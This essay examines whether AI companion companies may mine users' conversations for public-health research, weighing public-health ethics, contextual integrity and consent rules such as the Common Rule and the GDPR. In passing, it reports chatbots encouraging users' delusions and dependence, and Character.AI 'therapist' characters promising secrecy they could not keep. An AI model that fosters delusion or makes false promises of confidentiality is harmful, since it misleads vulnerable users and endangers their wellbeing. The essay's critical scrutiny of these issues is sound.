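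The researchers saw single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over months or check what happened afterwards. They found signs that users had adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and consider this a likely minimum because users who later regret something may not return to tell the chatbot. Problems became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed over that time. The study covers only Claude, which many people use for work. Rates might be much higher on an app sold for romance, but no comparable study of one has appeared.

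### Five tests

Useful findings don't by themselves justify an intrusion. Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed five conditions under which a public health measure may override values such as privacy or liberty. Health officials and ethicists still widely use them, and conversation mining meets some more easily than others.

A measure is effective only if it will probably protect public health. Counting the users whose delusions a chatbot encouraged can meet this test if the company will change the chatbot in response. A count of users who mention contaminated pills must reach someone who can warn the public before it protects anyone. Either count must also be accurate enough to act on.

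The proportionality condition requires the expected benefits to outweigh the privacy and other values that the measure infringes. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a program has to examine about 1,300 conversations to find one with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Nearly everyone whose conversation it examines therefore only adds to the total number examined. The intrusion on each of them is small if software does the reading and nobody keeps the result. It would be far greater if staff read the conversations, or if a violent partner learned from a leak what a user had said about him. The benefit could be large because a single change to a model can affect millions of later conversations.

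As Allen and Selgelid (2017) point out in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, the necessity condition set out by Childress and colleagues rules out a measure only if a less intrusive one would work equally well. The measure doesn't have to be the only possible way to reach the goal. Surveys are less intrusive than mining. For debt or domestic violence they may work about as well, especially in combination with police and court records, so mining could fail the condition. For delusions that users don't recognise as delusions, surveys work much worse. Whether mining is justified then depends on proportionality, because the necessity condition doesn't determine how much extra intrusion a better result is worth.

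Least infringement means keeping the intrusion as small as the goal allows. Allen and Selgelid argue that this is logically the same as necessity, but it is still a helpful prompt when designing a study. A company could examine a random sample from one week instead of every conversation all year. It could have software produce the summaries, delete them after the count and leave out towns and employers. It could also withhold small numbers, as the CDC researchers did for children. Childress and colleagues add that officials should prefer a voluntary programme to a compulsory one if it would achieve the goal. A company should therefore first ask whether it could answer its question using only volunteers' conversations.

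Companies currently do worst on the last condition, public justification. It requires those responsible for a measure to explain it to the people it affects and give reasons that those people could reasonably accept. Neither OpenAI's broad research clause nor Replika's promise to keep anonymised data internal meets that standard. A company could easily correct this by publishing the question and method before each study and the results afterwards, including unwelcome ones.

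### The duty to look

The public-health case is strongest for harm that the chatbot itself may cause. The company holds nearly all the evidence of such harm. If it already has software that can search its users' conversations and decides not to look, it is choosing to remain ignorant.

That choice has consequences because people tend to treat missing data as an absence of harm, which Mengesha and colleagues list among four basic problems with counting AI incidents. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine became safer partly by monitoring incidents systematically, but few laws require AI companies to report theirs. As of May 2026, the rules in California and New York covered only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system. The European Union's definition of a "serious incident" left out much that most people would call serious. The FTC's orders, described earlier,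 let a company answer that it had never looked for harms.

A company might say that it doesn't study users' conversations for signs of harm because it respects their privacy. That is reasonable if it deletes conversations quickly or encrypts them so that it can't read them. But it is hard to accept if the company already analyses the same conversations to train models or choose advertisements, because it would have to explain why its commercial purposes justify the intrusion and its users' safety doesn't.

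But a company's duty to find out whether its product causes harm doesn't entitle it to use any method it likes. It could recruit volunteers, run trials or give outside researchers a sample. The duty justifies reading people's conversations without their agreement only when these methods would miss the harm.

### No mandate and no ambulance

The main objection is that companies lack a health department's public authority. The CDC counts overdoses under laws that elected legislators passed and voters can change, while Luka and OpenAI have no such mandate. *The Continuity Trap in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues, 2026) points to statutory authority, public justification and proportionality as what must justify a new use of people's data when they have not consented to it. It also warns reviewers against treating one reassuring document as proof that everything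 else is in order. A privacy policy that permits aggregated analysis is such a document. It may show that the analysis is lawful, but not that the company has the public standing to conduct surveillance.

Companies also often have no way to act on what they find. Uruguay's national system for tracking suicide attempts covers all 97 emergency departments. Mental health teams can see new cases in real time and arrange follow-up care, and the health ministry checks that they do, according to *Development and Implementation of National Real-Time Surveillance System for Suicide Attempts*. A chatbot company that notices a rise in suicidal messages from one region has no clinics there, and it can't test a suspicious pill or shut down an illegal lender. Health officials have a rule against collecting data that nobody will use, which *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*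 derives from the need to balance benefits against risks. By that rule, being able to count such harms is not enough reason for a company to do it.

Supporters of mining can answer the second point fairly easily when the product causes the harm, because the company can change the product. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users expressed suicidal intent and 0.07% showed signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. OpenAI changed the model and the instructions that guide ChatGPT's behaviour. More than 170 doctors and psychologists helped it compare over 1,800 responses, and they found 39 to 52% fewer poor responses from the updated model than from an earlier one, GPT-4o. They disagreed about what counted as a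 good response in up to 29% of cases. ChatGPT answered better by the panel's standards, but to show that fewer users came to harm, OpenAI would have to repeat the original count and follow what happened to people.

The lack of a mandate is a more serious problem. Childress and colleagues note that private groups often have more freedom than governments in public health work because they don't have to justify it to the whole electorate. These groups must still respect privacy and autonomy and disclose their conflicts of interest. A company therefore doesn't need a public mandate to investigate its own product. But it can't simply adopt the argument for letting a health department proceed without consent, because users' duty to contribute depends on protections and a public purpose that the company can't guarantee on its own.

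A legislature could supply the missing authority by naming the harms that companies must count, limiting what they may keep, and requiring them to send the totals to a health department that has the staff to respond. The state laws on crisis referrals already do a little of this. Such a law is essential for contaminated drugs or illegal lending, because the company can't fix those problems itself. If a chatbot encourages dependence or delusion, the company can start work without a law, but users would have to trust that it had looked properly.

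## The contextual-integrity case against studying them

Even if a law authorized a company to count harms, Dana could still feel betrayed, because she told her companion about her plan to hurt herself, not a statistician. She might be right under the theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, proposed the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and expanded it in a book, *Privacy in Context* (2010).

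In the book, Nissenbaum argues that people care most that information flows appropriately, and she denies that privacy is a right to control information about oneself or to restrict other people's access to it. Citizens lose no privacy by reporting their earnings to the tax office, nor do patients by describing their symptoms to a doctor, but a patient does lose privacy if the doctor then tells her employer. In the 2004 article, which is mainly about surveillance in public places, Nissenbaum treats such flows as a form of injustice. She builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of social life has its own rules for distributing goods, so that wealth, for example, should not buy votes.

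### Five parameters and two stages

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information (such as a symptom, a salary or a vote), and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent", "required by law" or "for sale".

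A change in any one of these parameters can turn an acceptable flow into an unacceptable one. Street cameras change the transmission principle, even though, as their defenders often say, passers-by could see the same people anyway. Two people who pass in the street can see each other, while a person on camera can't see who is watching. Consent is only one possible transmission principle, and Nissenbaum doesn't think asking for it makes every flow appropriate.

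Under the theory, an evaluator first compares a flow of information with the settled norms of its setting. If a priest repeats what someone told him in confession, he breaks a norm, and the evaluator presumes that he has done wrong. In the second stage, the evaluator tests that presumption by considering who gains and who loses, then how the flow affects wider values such as fairness, freedom and autonomy, and finally whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

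The last test is the most distinctive, and Nissenbaum illustrates it with medicine. She argues that patients who fear their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, which endangers their own health and other people's. Confidentiality therefore serves medicine as well as the individual patient. The same could be true of AI companions, but whether users would stop confiding in them is an empirical question.

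### One disclosure, five recipients

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) applies contextual integrity to conversations that AI companies report to the police. In one case it describes, from September 2026, a Florida woman told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Software flagged her messages, staff reviewed them, Anthropic contacted the authorities and police arrested her. The paper compares each stage with the original conversation rather than with the previous stage, because a series of small changes can add up to a large one.

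The table below does the same for Dana's message. Its last column lists the parameters that differ from those of the message she first sent.

| Recipient | Sender | Subject | Type of information | Transmission principle | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | Dana | Dana | Her account of a plan for self-harm | In confidence, for a reply | Nothing |
| Company analyst | The company | Dana | Her account, labelled as a suicide risk | Under the privacy policy | Sender, recipient, type, principle |
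| University team | The company | Dana, unnamed | A summary of her account | Under a research agreement | Sender, recipient, type, principle |
| Health department | The university team | Users in her county | A monthly total | For public health use only | All five |
| Advertiser | The company | Dana | An inference that she sleeps badly | For payment | Sender, recipient, type, principle |

A company might reply that the first change never happened, because Dana sent her words to its servers and the company was the recipient all along. This reply has some merit. Chiu and Foote (2026) point out in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* that a friend on a messaging app is separate from the platform, whereas an AI companion is both the confidant and the system that collects the data. But Nissenbaum defines recipients by their roles, such as doctor, and comforting Dana is a different role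 from sorting her messages, even when one company does both.

It is harder to say what changes if no analyst is involved and the software that answers Dana also adds her to a count. The sender, recipient and subject stay the same. Only the use is new, and use is not one of the five parameters. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum to formalise the theory, has urged her to add it, and she wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. Cheon and colleagues instead include the purpose in the transmission principle, so that Dana's message passes to the companion on condition that it is used to generate a reply. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on companions' memory, similarly distinguishes retaining information from having permission to use it in a particular way. On this view, even the companion may remember a painful confession without being free to raise it again.

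### Therapist, friend, diary or app

The first stage of judgment requires settled norms, but AI companions are too new to have many of their own. Evaluators therefore borrow norms from an older setting, and the verdict depends heavily on which setting they choose.

If Dana is simply using consumer software, mining is unremarkable. Companies routinely analyse how customers use their products, and some claim much broader rights. Zhan and colleagues found that Grok's terms of service contain a licence to share users' content for "any purpose", in conflict with its own privacy policy. By these standards, even the advertiser in the table may be doing nothing unusual. Nissenbaum has long resisted this view, warning in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) against treating the internet as mainly commercial. Her theory defines a setting by its roles, activities and purposes rather than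 by place, so confiding through an app doesn't make the norms of apps the right ones for Dana's conversations.

Therapy has much stricter norms. A therapist who let a software company's product staff read her notes would clearly break them, and selling information to an advertiser would be worse. But confidentiality has recognised exceptions for therapists and doctors. Cheon and colleagues note that rules on confidential counselling generally let counsellors warn someone who can prevent serious harm, and doctors must report certain diseases to health departments. If the companion is like a therapist, the company might therefore legitimately send the health department a monthly total. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot has no professional duty of confidentiality.

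Friendship has no comparable exception for statistics. Most people would forgive a friend who called an ambulance, but not one who kept a record of their crises for a university. One companion user whom Chiu and Foote interviewed said that among humans, if you tell someone else's secrets, "you're not going to be their friend anymore." All four of the later flows in the table, including the one to the health department, look wrong by the norms of friendship.

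The privacy norms for a diary are stricter still, because it has no recipient. Anyone who reads it without permission intrudes, and a program that reads it only to produce counts arguably does too. But Dana, unlike someone writing in a diary, wanted an answer.

Users themselves make several of these comparisons. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) studied 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit communities and found that as people grew closer to their chatbots, they came to treat the conversations as intimate records, much like a diary. One user compared companies' storage of intimate details to "having surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends". Another, angry that a company would train its model on role-play, wrote, "that's MY story". However, the posts were found by searching for terms such as "privacy" and "delete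 data", so they came mainly from people who were already thinking about privacy.

Surveys of ordinary users give a more moderate picture. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users how sensitive they considered 14 kinds of personal information. The users rated chatbot conversations as more sensitive than emails, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as a record of the websites they had visited. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Zhang et al. (2026) examined how people think about disclosing a disability to an AI assistant. Participants had detailed views on what the assistant should do with the information, but much sparser views about the company behind it.

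So users seem to have norms for the companion and only vague ones for the analyst. Cheon and colleagues fill the gap with a strict baseline, under which a company may use conversations only to generate replies and must justify any other use. They openly say that this baseline is a normative choice, not a norm they observed among users. But a company could just as openly choose the norms of consumer software, so adherents need a reason to prefer the stricter baseline.

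### Products designed to feel like friends

The best reason not to study these conversations is that companies design companions to behave like friends, and people confide more as a result. *Before Bringing It Up* cites a three-week study in which participants confided more deeply in a chatbot that disclosed things about itself. Several of the 15 users in Chiu and Foote's study, most of whom used Replika, said the companion's memory and emotional tone had led them to share more than they intended. One said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake".

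A company that obtains a confidence by imitating a friend can't fairly switch to the norms of software when deciding what to do with that confidence. The company knows what kind of relationship it is imitating and benefits from what people say within it, so it is reasonable to expect the company to honour the norms of that relationship, whether or not anyone believes the chatbot is really a friend. The argument is stronger if the chatbot has promised secrecy, as Character.AI's "therapist" characters did when researchers asked them.

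Companies can answer that few users are naive about this. Participants in Chiu and Foote's study gave false names, withheld photographs and distrusted the companies while trusting the companions. Some worried more about a company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much, and one accepted that companies would use conversations to improve their products. This weakens any claim that mining would shock every user. But giving a false name is better evidence that a user expected the company to read her messages than that she thought it had a right to read them. Many participants also felt uncertain or powerless about what companies did with their data.

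The argument also applies more strongly to some products than to others. One participant was more careful with ChatGPT than with their companion, and described ChatGPT as "the very intelligent box that I put information into". An assistant that shows no affection and doesn't invite confessions has fewer of a friend's obligations, even though it receives many of the same disclosures. A companion company could weaken the case against it by having its chatbot tell users, early and plainly, that analysts study their conversations. That might make the companion feel less like a friend, which is presumably why companies put such information in a privacy policy instead.

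### Why removing names does not settle it

De-identification makes it harder to embarrass a user with a message she wrote, and companies often treat that as sufficient protection. Adherents of contextual integrity disagree because passing the message on may itself be wrong. Someone who describes a friend's suicidal thoughts at a dinner party has betrayed her even if the other guests never learn her name. Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, faced a similar objection in 2022 for sharing anonymised conversations with a company it had founded.

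Tran and colleagues tested how much such protections matter to users. Their 300 participants each rated how appropriate it would be to share their ChatGPT conversations in 30 scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, purpose, location, content and safeguards. The average rating was 37.6. Ratings fell by about four points if nobody had told the user, by two if identifying details remained and by just over one if the conversations were not anonymised. Even when the company had asked for consent in advance, anonymised the conversations and removed identifying details, the estimated rating for sharing them with a hospital to improve users' experience with AI was only 41.

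The theory also implies that recipient and purpose should matter a great deal, but in the same study Tran and colleagues found no significant difference between a hospital and an insurance company, or between assessing mental health and personalising advertisements. Nissenbaum cites two earlier studies in which people did respond to all five parameters. The ChatGPT users may have distrusted every recipient, or brief invented scenarios may be a poor way to discover norms. Zhang et al. cite a complaint by Shvartzshnaider and Duddu that much research on chatbots uses contextual integrity as a checklist and neglects the practices of real communities. The same criticism applies to an evaluator who only fills in a table like the one above.

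Removing names also doesn't settle what software may infer, such as depression from Dana's complaints about her sleep. Nissenbaum argues that information about pregnancy or heart disease has its own norms, which still apply when a company infers it from more ordinary data, even though companies tend to assume that they may infer anything from data they obtained legitimately. Her example is the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still be appalled that it knows about a pregnancy. The label "depressed" would therefore need the protection appropriate to health information.

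Nissenbaum defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, and adherents of her view should concede that a final count of several thousand users reveals almost nothing personal about Dana. Their objection applies mainly to the earlier step, when someone reads Dana's message to produce the count, and it is weaker if only software reads it.

Findings can also harm a group without identifying any of its members. Nissenbaum gives the example of "rural everlasting", a label that data brokers invented for older, less educated people with little wealth who live in the countryside. People given this label may get fewer discounts or pay different prices. Mining conversations could create similar categories. If a study found that night-shift workers in one county often talk about suicide, an insurer or employer could treat all of them worse, including those who have never used a chatbot.

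Stronger technical protection would not prevent this. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) discusses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change a published result. Training a hiring program under this limit would protect the people in its training data, but the program could still infer secrets about later applicants.

Group harm is a serious concern, but if it were enough to rule out mining, it would also rule out much of epidemiology. The CDC's overdose figures also single out groups, and a survey could produce the same finding about night-shift workers even if everyone who answered had consented. The danger is a better reason to restrict who may use the findings, and for what, than to leave the question unstudied.

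### When the theory permits mining

Contextual integrity doesn't forbid mining outright, because the second stage of judgment can approve a flow that breaks existing norms. Nissenbaum says that many novel flows may be highly beneficial and that always resisting them would make a theory far too conservative. In an example close to the public-health case, she writes that the theory may support giving health officials patients' information against the patients' preferences, so that officials can trace a toxic chemical or a restaurant with poor hygiene. Her reason is that people now understand contagion and environmental hazards better.

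Suppose Dana's company wants to count how often its companion encourages delusions. If only software reads the messages and the company deletes its working data, Dana loses little and future users could gain a lot. It would be unfair to examine people in crisis and then hide the results, so the company should publish them. The count also serves the purpose of the setting, because a companion exists to support its users and fails at that if it makes them ill. This flow could well pass all three tests.

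A count of users who mention contaminated pills is harder to defend on the last test. It would serve public health but has little to do with companionship, so it must be justified mostly by the lives it might save. The advertiser's flow is the hardest to defend because it benefits the company but harms Dana, takes advantage of her distress and gives her a good reason to say less next time.

Evaluators can also recommend changes to a flow instead of simply allowing or banning it. Nissenbaum compares this with the control of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that terrorists have used in bombs. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security proposed registering people who bought more than a set amount, rather than banning sales. A company could similarly limit who receives its findings, release only totals and let auditors check how it produced them.

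Each new use of a conversation needs its own justification. Cheon and colleagues argue that even when a company is right to report a threat, the state needs a separate justification for using the conversation to punish the user. They accept automated detection and staff review to prevent abuse, provided that companies disclose the scope and standards. A company that changes the flow of information must justify the change. By the same reasoning, a company that may count delusions in users' messages to repair its chatbot must still justify giving those messages to a university.

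Few companies explain themselves in that much detail. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six large US AI companies and found that none of the companies disclosed which facts would lead it to report a user to the police, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. Reporting users to the police has far graver consequences for them than counting them in a statistical study, so if companies are this vague about police reports, users have little reason to expect a proper justification for a study.

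### Old norms and new technology

Some critics think contextual integrity gives too much weight to established practice. Gajavalli and colleagues object that once posting photographs online has become normal, the theory can't identify a violation in it, even after new software lets strangers turn those photographs into fake pornography. They also say it can't deal with inferred information, which is an overstatement. The difficulty Nissenbaum acknowledges concerns raw signals such as mouse clicks, which mean nothing until someone interprets them, whereas sentences in a conversation with a companion already have meaning.

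*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* imagines judges applying the theory in court and explains how companies could exploit its respect for existing norms. A company that changes its practices gradually never departs far from what users expect, and each change becomes part of the standard for judging the next. Something like this may already be happening with companions. Replika has dropped its promise not to share conversations with other companies, and people who join today may think companions have always shared them.

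Nissenbaum gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes that they balance many interests. She accepts that critics may call this naive, since powerful people often shape norms to suit themselves. She hopes that the second stage will expose such norms. She adds that evaluators can assess a new practice by its effects on interests, values and purposes even if they can't find an older practice to compare it with. This answers the problem of gradual change well, but only if someone examines the practice without waiting for users to complain.

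The objection that the theory gives no determinate answer is harder to meet. Rule (2019) criticised the theory's normative arguments in *Contextual Integrity and its Discontents*, and *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* develops the point using Google's search engine. Adherents have compared Google to a public library, which keeps readers' borrowing confidential. Google could reply that its users are customers, and advertisers might describe the setting differently again. Libraries also ask for proof of identity before they issue a card, so under this comparison Google could be entitled to demand identification before anyone searches. The same difficulty arises for Dana. If the norms of therapy govern her companion, her conversations are confidential, but the companion may report her if she threatens someone.

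The article also objects that the second stage doesn't rank values, so a judge who cared most about efficiency could reach the opposite verdict from one who cared most about dignity. Nissenbaum defends her theory as no worse than others that rely on social norms. Some evidence suggests that people can apply it consistently once they have agreed on a baseline. In Cheon and colleagues' study, three of the researchers separately made 48 judgments about the companies' policies and ended in unanimous agreement on 41. But they had already chosen the baseline, and they were judging what the policies disclosed, not whether an information flow was right.

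*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* suggests, as one remedy, giving priority to one party's understanding of the setting. If users' understanding had priority, a companion would not count as ordinary software merely because the company describes it that way. But this would not produce a single verdict, since one user may think of her companion as a friend while another thinks of it as a diary or a clever machine.

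## The view that only consent makes it right

On the consent view, studying a conversation is right only if the person who confided has agreed to it. Neither a large public benefit nor a promise to keep names private can replace that agreement. Some users think of their companion as a friend and others as a clever machine, and a simple way to handle this difference is to let each user decide what happens to their own conversations.

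The view comes from research ethics, and its best-known statement is the Belmont Report of 1979 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). A US national commission wrote it after reports of abuse in medical experiments. Its first principle, respect for persons, is to treat people as capable of making their own choices and to protect those who are less able to choose. The commission concluded that, in most research, this means people must take part "voluntarily and with adequate information". It also considered it disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs for a considered judgment, unless there is a compelling reason to do so.

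On this view, a study can wrong Dana without harming her. If researchers count her message, publish a total and delete everything else, she may never learn of it or suffer from it, but they have still used her for a purpose she had no chance to refuse. The second part of the principle strengthens the objection, because many of the people researchers most want to study are in distress. The commission also warned against choosing subjects because they are easy to reach or in a weak position, and both are often true of people who confide in a chatbot at 2 a.m.

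### The Common Rule, step by step

The Common Rule is the US regulation that puts these principles into law. Suppose staff at the company that runs Dana's companion and a university team with a federal grant both want to study her conversations. The regulation's text, in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), sets out a series of tests to apply to each study.

The rule applies only to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates (section 46.101(a)). It covers the university team because of its grant. If the company uses its own staff and money, it has no duty under the rule to ask Dana or to consult an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve research on people at universities and other covered bodies. Separate Food and Drug Administration rules could apply to a chatbot sold as a medical treatment, but they generally don't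 apply to an app sold for friendship.

The university team must next determine whether its work counts as research. Section 46.102(l) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, which covers a study of how chatbots encourage delusions. The section excludes public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts, supports, requests, orders, requires or authorizes. The exclusion covers only what the authority needs to detect or investigate a health problem, and the examples include "increases in injuries from using consumer products". A monthly count of delusions linked to one app could well qualify if a state health department ordered it.

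Under section 46.102(k), a company becomes a public health authority only if a public agency with official responsibility for health gives it a contract or a grant of authority. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, adds in *Public Health Authority and Surveillance Activities* (2020) that a partnership with an agency isn't enough. The committee wants officials to read the exclusion narrowly, limit any grant of authority to a defined task and publish the grant where the public can easily find it. The exclusion doesn't cover later research on surveillance data. A state could therefore order a count of delusions without anyone's consent, but a professor who then used the same records to study why some users are more susceptible would be subject to the Common Rule.

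If the work is research, the team must ask whether it involves identifiable private information (section 46.102(e)). Private information includes what a person provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect will not be made public. Dana's message fits that description fairly well. The information is identifiable if the investigator knows or could readily find out who wrote it. If the company sends the team only summaries without names or identifying details, the study falls outside the rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) explains.

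Even a team that reads Dana's messages with her name attached may not need her consent. Section 46.104(d)(4) exempts secondary research if the investigators record nothing that could readily identify her, don't contact her and don't try to re-identify anyone. The rule requires agencies to re-examine its definition of "identifiable" at least every four years. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators already consider that definition too weak because AI makes re-identification easier.

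Only a study that keeps identifiable records, for example to match Dana's conversations with her hospital visits, reaches the question of consent. An IRB may waive consent on five conditions (section 46.116(f)):

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
- The team could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
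- The team could not practicably do it without identifiable information.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare.
- The team will give people further information afterwards, where that is appropriate.

SACHRP expects many studies of health data to meet the minimal-risk test if they protect confidentiality. That is less obvious for a record of suicidal thoughts, because a leak would be unlikely but Dana could lose her job if it happened.

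An IRB is absolutely barred from waiving consent in one case, when researchers asked Dana for broad consent to future studies and she refused. This rule respects her choice, but it also gives researchers a reason not to ask, because a team that never asked can still apply for a waiver.

The Common Rule is thus much more permissive than the principle behind it. Someone who holds the consent view strictly would object to the exemption for de-identified records, which protects Dana from exposure but gives her no say. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, describes a 2024 paper arguing that removing names may not be enough to justify skipping consent when the people studied are vulnerable, as they often are in digital mental health. The 2024 paper recommends that researchers also produce socially valuable knowledge, share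 benefits and burdens fairly, be open about how they use data, let people withdraw their data, give those affected a say in the design, and report the results responsibly. A company could adopt all six conditions without any change in the law.

### Facebook's experiment

The best-known example of a company outside the Common Rule is Facebook's study of emotional contagion. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some of their friends' cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another. A Facebook researcher and two academics published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer cheerful posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Although the effect was tiny, the study provoked a large public reaction.

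In the paper, users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy counted as informed consent. That policy didn't mention research until a few months after the experiment. Cornell University's review board decided it didn't need to review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The journal later published a statement of concern about the lack of consent, but accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the Common Rule.

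The case for asking first was stronger for Facebook's experiment, which changed what people saw, than it is for conversation mining, which only examines what they wrote. But a company can easily do both. If it gives half its users a warmer companion, then mines conversations to see which half becomes more dependent, it is running an experiment much like Facebook's on people who may be far more fragile. The division of labour in Facebook's study is also easy to repeat. If a company does all the reading and gives a university only a table of results, an ethics committee may never examine the part that affects users.

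### The European route

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private companies as well as universities, even when a company funds its own research. Article 9 restricts the use of special categories of data, such as health data. Besides explicit consent, its exceptions include public interest in public health, and scientific research or statistics. The public health and research exceptions must rest on EU or national law, so a company can't invoke them merely because its study is useful. What the law allows may also differ between countries.

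Researchers who rely on an exception must still have safeguards. Under Article 89, they should use no more data than they need, replace names with codes where that is compatible with the study, and use anonymous data if they can. European law therefore rejects the strict consent view too, but it requires the company to find a legal ground before it studies Dana's message.

This part of the law may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the EU's digital rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, the package would automatically treat further use of personal data for research as compatible with the original purpose of collection. It would also add the GDPR's first definition of scientific research. The Commission's draft, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts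 as Scientific Research?* (2026), requires research to aim at society's general knowledge and wellbeing and to meet ethical standards, but allows it to also "further a commercial interest".

That last clause might let a companion company that mined conversations both to understand loneliness and to improve its product call the work research. The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file disagree about the definition. Wyber reports that Aura Salla wants to base it on the international standard for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand would drop the commercial clause and limit research to independent work in the public interest. A 2026 draft from the presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, similarly lists independence, public interest and verifiable results among the features of research. If a company studied its own users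 and kept the findings internal, its work would lack at least the verifiable results.

The member states agreed a common position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. That plan could have taken some coded records outside the GDPR, including conversations that a company had passed to a university with a number in place of Dana's name. None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its own position in February, after which it must negotiate with the member states. In its late-November *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, Science Europe, an association of research funders and institutions, was still asking for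 changes to the definition.

### Five ways to ask

Companies and researchers can ask for consent in very different ways, and the cheapest methods give users the least choice.

Terms of service cost almost nothing and cover every user, so they produce complete data, but they are poor evidence that anyone agreed. Eysenbach, writing about the terms that the helpline Crisis Text Line showed to people in crisis, accepts that hardly anyone can have read them. Many companion users pay, so they fall outside the argument, made by some defenders of this method, that people implicitly accept the study of their data in return for a free service. The larger problem is that users who reject a companion's terms lose the companion, whereas the Common Rule requires researchers to tell people that they can refuse without losing any benefit they would otherwise have (section 46.116(b)(8)).

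An opt-out setting removes that penalty, because Dana can switch off research and keep talking. Since most people leave settings alone, the company still gets data on nearly everyone. But her silence may mean only that she never found the setting. European law doesn't accept silence or a pre-ticked box as consent, so an opt-out can't supply the explicit consent that health data may need. It can still be a useful safeguard when a company relies on another legal ground. The setting should list research separately from model training, because a user may be happy to help with a study of suicide risk but not with training the next model, or the reverse.

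With broad consent, Dana agrees once to a range of future studies. Section 46.116(d) of the Common Rule requires researchers to describe the kinds of research clearly enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. They must also say which information they might use, whether they might share it, what sorts of institutions might study it, and how long the information might be used, which can be indefinitely. Unless they plan to tell her about each study, they must warn her that she might have refused some of them. Broad consent lets researchers investigate a harm that nobody had thought of when she signed, such as a delusion that a new version of the chatbot encourages. But Dana gives up control over the details, and her agreement becomes less meaningful as the years pass.

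Broad consent has another drawback for people at risk. Under the Common Rule, studies that rely on it can be exempt from full ethics review, but only if the researchers don't plan to give participants their individual results (section 46.104(d)(8)). Researchers who used this exemption to study suicidal messages couldn't plan to tell Dana what they found about her. The companion would still need another way to offer her help.

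Asking again for each study gives her the most control. Anthropic does something like this with Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that interviews users of Claude. Participants choose during the session whether Anthropic may publish their de-identified answers or share them with outside researchers and journalists. Anthropic may also combine the answers with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude, which could connect what people say about themselves with what they do. But repeated requests tire people, and more drop out each time. The method is also slow, and someone who knows that this month's study is about dependence may write to her companion differently.

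Users can also donate their chat histories directly to researchers. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on technology's social effects, favours donation alongside access to companies' data. Researchers who receive a history from Dana don't need the company's permission, and they can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access. They can also read months of her conversations and ask her how lonely she feels, which they couldn't do with a sample of single exchanges. The center gives the example of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. Parts of his conversations became public only because his family found them and sued. The center advised the family's lawyers, so it isn't neutral about the case, but its point about long records is sound.

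Donation has practical drawbacks. The Center for Humane Technology concedes that collecting chat histories is slow and expensive, that samples are small and that people eager to donate may differ from other users. WildChat, a large public collection of donated conversations, consists mostly of exchanges with obsolete models, and researchers can't be sure why people contributed. Donors may also reveal more than they realise, including about relatives and friends who never consented. Better tools could reduce some of these problems. Half a million people have joined UK Biobank, a British health study, so large-scale voluntary participation is possible.

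### Consent during a crisis

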